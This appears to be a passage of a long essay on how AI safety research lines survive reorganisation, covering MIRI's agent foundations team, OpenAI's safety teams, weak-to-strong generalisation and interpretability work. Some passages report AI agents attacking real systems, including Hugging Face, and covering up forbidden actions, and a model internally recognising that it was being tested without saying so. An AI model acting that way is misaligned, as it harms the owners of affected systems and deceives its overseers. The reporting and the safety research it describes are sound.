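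The decision was a change of strategy, and MIRI could have afforded to continue. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025.

The leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. The group would not have needed its own charity, because MIRI would have received its donations and managed them in restricted funds. MIRI already sponsored AI Impacts, a research project, in this way. The leaders decided that parting was better, though the newsletter did not explain why.

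A reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI would not sponsor people who were already working on the remaining problems, since someone would have to solve them during the pause in AI development that MIRI wanted. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still supported some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee considered the work worthwhile on balance. The reader's objection still has force, because fiscal sponsorship would have required much less of MIRI's money and attention than employing the team.

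Agent foundations ran without a break at MIRI for about ten years, from the 2014 agenda to June 2024, which is as long as assistance games have run at Berkeley so far. The Berkeley work depended on a professor whom nobody could easily overrule, while the work at MIRI depended on the continued confidence of two leaders. MIRI's staff positions were permanent only in that they had no end date.

### After MIRI

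Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been out of work for a little over a month when he asked readers of LessWrong for support through Patreon, a service for regular small donations. The discussions that led to the closure, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. His highest tier was initially $50 a month. One reader urged him to add a $10,000 tier, arguing that nobody could choose an option he didn't offer.

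Demski planned to continue what he called the Tiling Agents programme, which studies when an agent will preserve its safety properties as it modifies itself or builds a successor. Suppose an agent takes only actions it has proved safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking every future action, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't prove this about itself. The agent can therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

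Other researchers have kept the subject going on a small scale. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under tiling agents. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, has led an independent group called Dovetail. Iliad, which organises a series of conferences on agent foundations, planned the third for 2–6 March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 35 attendees.

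The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two awards to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. The main panel of the fund's three, which included Bourgon and Soares, recommended only $43,000 of the combined $244,000. A panel concerned with freedom recommended $161,000, and the rest came from an average of all the evaluators' views. We can't tell from these totals what Bourgon or Soares thought of AFFINE, and the main panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI itself. The same announcement names MIRI as the charity that would receive half of a $593,000 award to the Eisenstat Research Program, so MIRI was willing to handle money for at least one outside research group a year after it declined to do so for its own former team.

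The investor Jaan Tallinn provided all the money in that round. The 2018 guide for donors had already warned that the field should not depend on a single funder, however good. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for grants may therefore go from depending on two leaders to depending on one donor, with shorter commitments.

A seminar that also uses the name AFFINE offers newcomers a way into the field. According to its listing, the *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at a chateau in the Czech countryside and was free to attend. It had thirty participants, and Demski was one of the mentors. The organisers believe that most training programmes push people towards problems that can yield results within months, so they told participants not to attempt anything they could make real progress on in a month. They found this hard to get across, because participants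 kept looking for a hidden standard they would be judged by.

Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average. This is evidence that they enjoyed it, but not that any of them will still be working on agent foundations in five years, and some had never intended to become researchers. In mid-2026 AFFINE asked for only enough money to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar for January.

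### Did the separation help?

The newsletter's readers disagreed about the separation from the start. One first thought it "a really bad move" and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, this reader decided the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money, control their budget and set their own agenda, than in one that had no hope for their work. Another pointed out that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might now be willing to fund the mathematics.

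These are good reasons to leave an organisation that has lost faith in the work, but they apply only if a new one is ready, and in June 2024 none was. The reader who had drafted the letter was helping the team look for a fiscal sponsor, and reported that the team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. The likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. Some people welcomed this, since researchers who choose their own directions may explore more. But such an organisation differs from a group of colleagues who have worked together for years, which Soares had claimed in 2018 was MIRI's main advantage.

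The separation was probably right, but MIRI handled the transition poorly. It began scaling back alignment research in late 2020, so it had more than three years to help the team find a new institutional home while still paying its salaries. MIRI could have afforded this, since AFFINE's two awards together come to about 4% of the $5.6 million MIRI expected to spend in 2024. The research survived, and at least Demski kept working on the same questions.

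AI may also make it easier to work without a team. Demski told AFFINE that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8, he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way. AFFINE's organisers agree that AI is becoming very good at well-defined mathematics, but they expect it to help much less with finding the right questions, which they consider the most important part of agent foundations.

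### What secrecy cost

When Soares announced the non-disclosure policy, he listed its likely drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, to get useful criticism from outside, and to show donors that its work deserved support. People elsewhere who cared about the same problems would find it harder to collaborate. He expected most of these drawbacks to occur in full, but thought the policy would still speed up research overall.

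Demski came to the opposite view about speed. After leaving MIRI, he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that in his impression this slows it down significantly. His time there had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the team found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. Both men were judging from experience at the same institute, without a comparison group.

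MIRI's earlier and later research are easier to compare by how much outsiders could use afterwards. Reflective oracles and logical induction, which MIRI published in 2015 and 2016, still appear in new theoretical work ten years later. MIRI withheld the technical details of the research it began in 2017, so other people can't build on it or learn exactly why it failed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because MIRI concluded that the later research was not good enough, and publishing it might not have changed that. But a detailed account of MIRI's failed attempt to replace gradient descent could have saved others from repeating it.

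Agent foundations suffered less, because MIRI kept publishing some of it. In 2018, Garrabrant and Demski published an introduction to embedded agency, and Garrabrant released a set of exercises for newcomers. But MIRI held back some of this work too. Soares said that year that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI called its recent public results relatively small by comparison. Colleagues could ask Soares about the solution, but outsiders who wanted to work on tiling had to wait for the paper or solve the problem themselves.

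Secrecy also makes a research line more dependent on the organization that hosts it. Funders can't assess work they aren't allowed to read, so researchers who lose their jobs have less to show them. Outsiders also have less to continue if the team breaks up. When MIRI adopted the policy, it expected to go on employing the people who knew the results, but less than six years later it no longer had an agent foundations team.

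## OpenAI's safety teams: large resources and repeated reorganisation

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Training on human ratings (RLHF) would not be enough for such systems, because people can't reliably rate work they can't follow. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years.

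The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Other AI models would help train this system by checking work too hard for people to check. The team would then search the system's behaviour and inner workings for problems. To test this search, the team would deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether it caught them.

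Most of this work requires models close to the best available and the chips to run them. OpenAI later argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do such work, even as it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, made Superalignment his main research focus and led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

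### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. Its chips came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more between revisions. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

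The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage dated from the start, which would mean the team went short even while it had a co-founder's backing.

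The wording of the pledge makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke it. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be supplied over four years ending in July 2027. If it had secured 100 units, it had to supply 20, an average of 5 a year, but it could have supplied 1 or 2 a year and left the rest until the end. Once the company was using 1,000 units a year, 5 units would be only 0.5% of its total. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which schedule applied.

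In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI about its pledge of computing power, and what percentage it was dedicating to safety research if it did not plan to keep that promise. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced. In the original announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this account. But it promised the computing power to "the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety in general.

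In 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the cost of running them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is similar to the earlier one but measures something different, and OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing power the monitoring uses.

The evidence that Superalignment was short of resources is strong, because the sources agreed and OpenAI's reply was about the company as a whole. Outsiders can't check the company-wide claim because OpenAI has not published the necessary figures.

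### Four teams and a merger

| Team | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear; its leader previously ran Policy Research | October 2024 | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | 33 months, or still running after more than three years |

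Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told Superalignment's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that the team would become part of broader research efforts. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. By August, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained, according to Fortune (2024).

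AGI Readiness advised OpenAI's leaders on how well the company and the world were prepared for such systems. It closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the economists would move under the new chief economist and other teams would take the rest of the staff. He was also arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. OpenAI said in a statement carried by NBC DFW that it fully supported his decision to continue his policy research elsewhere.

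Brundage left partly because of publication review. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but for him the limits had "become too much". He found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because OpenAI was so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles.

Staff of the dissolved teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but those jobs might not let them continue their research. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified in 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that she had seen no opening to focus on the work she wanted to do. She left, Piedmont Exedra reported.

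Mission Alignment existed to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to study how to align models. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say exactly where. Any project that Brundage handed over in October 2024 had thus lost two teams in about 16 months.

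In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under the same executive as research. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that they would answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. It was the second such change in less than two years. OpenAI holds that safety work belongs inside model development, which has the advantage that people who find a fault during training can get it fixed before release. But the arrangement suits research on the next model better than research that may take ten years, because the longer research then competes for staff and chips with work the company can use at once.

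The dispute about the Preparedness team followed within weeks. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks, and designed safeguards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut it down at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report along with OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to OpenAI, research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior people lead work on separate subjects, so the disagreement is largely over whether they still form a team. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks together.

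In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the website Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not given details of the breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

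None of the teams with known dates has lasted as long as a typical doctorate, though Preparedness still might if OpenAI's account is correct. Only Superalignment was mainly an alignment research programme. The others advised executives, explained the company's mission or tested models for danger, so their closures are weak evidence of how long a company keeps a research line going.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation after Superalignment

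Superalignment published its best-known result in December 2023, five months before the team ended. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. They had no such system to test, so they used a small model in place of the person and had it supervise a large one.

They first trained the small model on correct answers to part of a dataset and had it label the rest, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

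(weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels gets 75%. The large model has gained 15 of the 30 possible points, so the score is 0.5. A score of zero means the large model does no better than its supervisor. The score is unreliable when the small model is close to the ceiling. If they are two percentage points apart, an error of half a point in the large model's accuracy changes the score by 0.25.

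A large model can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from reading text. The labels may be enough to show it which task to do, even if many of them are wrong. The danger is that it also learns to copy the mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(prediction, weak label) + α · CE(prediction, the model's own best guess)

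CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a target. When α is zero, the large model is trained only to imitate its supervisor. A higher α lets it keep confident answers that differ from the supervisor's.

On a set of 22 language tasks, a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with plain training and nearly 80% with the confidence term. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, it was around 10% and rarely above 20%. This last result matters because, of the three kinds of task, predicting preferences is the closest to how companies train their assistants.

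Burns and colleagues also noted two differences between the experiment and the real problem. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's mistakes. GPT-4 was also trained on a lot of human writing about tasks like these, whereas a superhuman system may need abilities that no human text demonstrates.

OpenAI released code for running the experiment on open models, and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems. Researchers elsewhere soon took up the question:

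- At Stanford and Microsoft, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound on how much the strong model improves. For squared error, and under assumptions about what the strong model can learn, its error is at most the weak model's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the strong model's error is at most 0.15.
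- At MIT and Northwestern, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when a student can correct its teacher. Roughly, it helps if the examples the teacher gets wrong resemble many that it gets right.
- EleutherAI, a nonprofit that works with open models, repeated the experiment in 2024 and found the effect there too. None of the modifications it tried gave a reliable improvement.
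- Yang and colleagues (2024), mostly at Renmin University in Beijing, tested a failure that the original score can hide. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, they found that a strong model may behave well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and badly where it is not.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI and named weak-to-strong generalisation as one of his new team's subjects. In 2026 Anthropic used the same score to test whether AI agents could do alignment research. Two of its researchers spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. A group of Claude agents then recovered 97%. But Anthropic found no significant improvement when it applied the agents' best method to one of its production models.

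The research line is about three years old. It spent at most ten months in the Superalignment team and continues at Anthropic. It is unclear whether OpenAI continued it internally. In May 2026 the company declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Outside researchers clearly took up the line in the theorems and the EleutherAI experiments, while Anthropic's work on it partly reflects a founder of the line changing employers.

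Company resources mattered at the beginning. In 2023, only a few organisations could have trained GPT-4 on a small model's labels, and the large gap between the two models attracted attention. Later researchers could study the same question with much smaller models, but they cannot easily test whether a method works on the newest ones, so that part still depends on companies.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

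Companies also break up successful teams. Google DeepMind began work in 2018 on AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Two of its developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that the dedicated team no longer existed. Some members had left the company, and others had moved to other Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind launched. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

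John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, was not surprised. He thought DeepMind had picked a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded, and it did. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to them.

Outside groups were already working on such questions. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold2 in 2021, and a group led from Columbia University built OpenFold, a version that others could retrain. In 2024, DeepMind at first published a description of AlphaFold3 without the code, and many scientists protested. It released the code six months later for non-commercial use. By then other groups were building their own versions from the description, including Boltz-1 at MIT, which companies may also use. Withholding the code caused delay and duplicated work but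 did not stop other groups from building these versions.

Protein-structure researchers had advantages that most alignment researchers lack. Biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures in a public database, and Moult had co-founded CASP, a blind test that compares predictions with structures nobody has released yet. Neither belonged to DeepMind, so the company could dissolve its team without taking away the data or the test. It also kept AlphaFold's own database of more than 200 million predictions online.

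### What outsiders need in order to continue

Weak-to-strong generalisation and AlphaFold both gave outside researchers a clear question and a score they could calculate themselves. The public methods were detailed enough to repeat, and outsiders had data and models to try them on. Having code made this quicker. The original models mattered less, since researchers outside OpenAI could prove a theorem about weak supervision or run the experiment on a smaller scale without GPT-4.

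Debate also began at OpenAI, and others could take it up from a published description too. Research on how a company's newest models behave is much harder to continue from outside. A former member of Preparedness can explain how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but cannot test one that OpenAI has not released. Balesni was working across companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Such work depends on access and permission, which he lost along with his job.

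Publication also can't preserve research that never took place. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back Superalignment's more ambitious ideas. Other researchers won't know what those ideas were unless the team's former members describe them publicly.

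## Mechanistic interpretability: a line that grew inside companies

### Why access matters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations a trained neural network performs. Engineers choose a network's structure and training data, but the training process sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. People who have the weights still don't know how the network reaches an answer, so researchers try to work out the steps. Singular learning theory is another approach to understanding networks, based on the mathematics of learning.

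The main argument for doing this research at a company is access. Anyone can pay to read what a commercial model writes, but interpretability requires the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep these private for their best models. Their own researchers can examine a model before its release, use the company's chips and see whether a method helps the people who train the next model. If it helps, the company has its own reason to keep funding the research.

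Several of OpenAI's safety teams closed despite having similar access. But company researchers started the interpretability line, produced many of its main results and have kept it going for about nine years.

### From features to attribution graphs

Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, started with networks that recognise images. In "Feature Visualization" (2017), they adjusted an image until it activated a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, to show what that neuron responded to.

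Next they asked how neurons work together. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that networks contain meaningful features, such as a wheel detector, that weights connect these features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In an image network called InceptionV1, they found a car detector that combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the same network detects curves. They then set the weights of a new network by hand so that it also detected curves, a demanding test of whether they had understood the original.

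Some neurons did not fit this account. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah's group explained this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature.

Suppose a layer with two neurons must represent three features, A, B and C. It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, their contributions add up. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero.

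| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely coincide. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs in 10,000. The arrangement also makes the neurons hard to interpret, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. In 2022 Anthropic showed that very small networks learn such arrangements when features are rare.

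Researchers then built sparse autoencoders to separate the features again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f, called latents, and rebuilds x from them. A common version of its training reduces

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the penalty for using many latents. In the example above, an autoencoder with three latents could assign one to each feature and rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) from B alone. In 2023 Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's scale, meaning that the person rating it could not even guess what it did.

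Attribution graphs connect such features into circuits. Researchers replace parts of a model with features learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, then trace which features activate which others on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". Five years after *Zoom In*, they were tracing circuits in a far larger network that works with language.

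### Three employers without a long gap

By 2019 Olah had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, where he and Nick Cammarata found the car circuit. *Zoom In* came out in March 2020, and more articles in the series followed in 2021. That year Olah and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic's first paper in this line appeared in December 2021 and was about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The few months between publications are too short to count as a gap.

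The line lost its journal at about the same time. Olah had co-founded Distill, which published interactive articles after outside review, including the Google Brain and OpenAI work. Its volunteer editors were burned out and suspended it in July 2021. Anthropic continued the format on its own website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The company's money has kept the site going, but Anthropic alone decides what appears there.

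OpenAI continued part of the work. In 2023 Cammarata started a project there that used one language model to explain another's neurons, and by its most generous measure it could interpret about 1.7% of them. Cammarata has since joined Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Dan Mossing, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, co-wrote an Anthropic paper in 2026. This line of research has survived partly because researchers who leave one company can usually continue it at another.

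Counted from 2017, mechanistic interpretability research is about nine years old. Its longest stretch in one organization is at Anthropic, where it has been running for five years. Research on assistance games has had ten years in one place, but interpretability has grown far more. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

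### What Anthropic's team does now

Anthropic has a standing interpretability research team. An experiment in its *Circuits Updates* (2025) is typical of the team's recent work on circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The researchers traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing the feature raised accuracy to 93%. This intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, although the task was chosen for its simplicity.

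In 2026 the team put more effort into tools for checking models before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The second copy receives only the description, so the description has to carry the information. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output never mentioned this. The check required access to the unreleased model.

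Some newcomers enter the field through the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows reported a new kind of sparse autoencoder in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026). That October, another fellow, Kola Ayonrinde, led work that improved Anthropic's "Jacobian lens", a method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

On 3 December 2026 the team announced a change of direction that had been under way for a year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team previously aimed mainly to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

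One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning will miss more. Another is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the explanation often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

Anthropic's researchers still build on earlier results, so the research line continues there. But understanding a whole network was the team's main goal for only about four years before the team changed strategy. Working close to the company's products gives Anthropic a reason to fund interpretability, and it also draws the team towards the company's current problems.

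### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind had changed course earlier. In a 2024 update, its interpretability team gave its two main goals as studying the basic science of sparse autoencoders and scaling them to larger models. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there reported that they were giving this research lower priority.

They had tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. The team used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) of kinds not in the training set. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

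The rival method was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. It takes little compute, and the basic method is decades old. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to fit accidental patterns in the training prompts, whereas they expected a detector that used only a few interpretable latents to detect the real concept and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

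Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A detector with a single latent could not fit the training data. One with about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap.

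Another measurement suggests that this happened because the autoencoders discarded information that mattered for the task. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, its score fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, compared with about 0.001 on the training prompts.

Inspecting the latents did help in one way, by revealing that some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, and doing so also helped the linear probe.

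### Whether the change was justified

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result did not justify a change of direction by itself, and that they also relied on similar findings elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that detectors built on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple methods across many datasets. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote that study, so it is not fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work. But Smith and colleagues also cite work by other groups on removing knowledge from models, steering their behaviour and detecting deception. However, an Anthropic study found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

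Giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority was a sound response to this evidence. The team had said what it expected, compared its favoured method with a good alternative and published the disappointing result. It also named the kinds of further autoencoder work it would welcome. Stopping for such reasons is not a failure of the institution hosting the research, and a group whose grant or product depended on the method might have found it harder to stop.

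In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, calling on researchers in universities and companies to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure progress on practical test tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested. Simple steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, had worked better there than more complex methods.

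This position is harder to defend, because a new method will often do worse than a simple one that people have refined for decades. A test of immediate usefulness can therefore end a line before it has had time to become useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability researchers have to do the work of opening up a model and then compete with methods that never look inside, so only work that improves a score survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The objection doesn't apply to DeepMind's own experiment, since a linear probe also reads a model's activations, but it is stronger against the advice to the whole field.

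In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the original reasoning. It reexamines the car circuit that he and Olah found in 2019 and concludes that they misread it. Under superposition, later neurons should recover the car feature from the dog neurons, but none do. It was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata knows of no other. When he trained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of the cases his group examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

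Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. It also comes from a company that sells interpretability. If he is right, though, researchers could have studied neurons directly, and much of the work on sparse autoencoders was unnecessary. DeepMind's result would then be evidence against using sparse autoencoders, but little evidence against the aim set out in *Zoom In*. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) set out Goodfire's evidence on language models about three weeks before Lindsey's update. Two of the largest teams in the field have therefore moved away from full understanding at a time when it may have become easier to reach.

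The episode is also evidence that money and access are not enough to correct mistakes. Companies had the staff and chips to recheck the 2019 example at any time, but by Cammarata's account the error went uncorrected for about seven years.

### Review before publication

A company can keep a research line going and still prevent others from using it. In spring 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved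 publication. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today, the first of which Google researchers published in 2017.

The interpretability team still published its negative results in 2025 and its case for pragmatism that December. Neither would have helped a competitor much, so they don't show how the reviewers would treat a finding that would. A six-month delay matters little to a line that has run for nine years, but a refusal is worse because outsiders never learn that the work exists.

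Control of the laboratory has since moved closer to Google, its parent company. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who thought the laboratory was losing independence. A Google spokesperson said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. One of the engineers said Google usually responds to poor performance by reorganising on a large scale and reallocating computing power, which would be a more serious threat to long-term research than an embargo.

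### Who could continue without the companies

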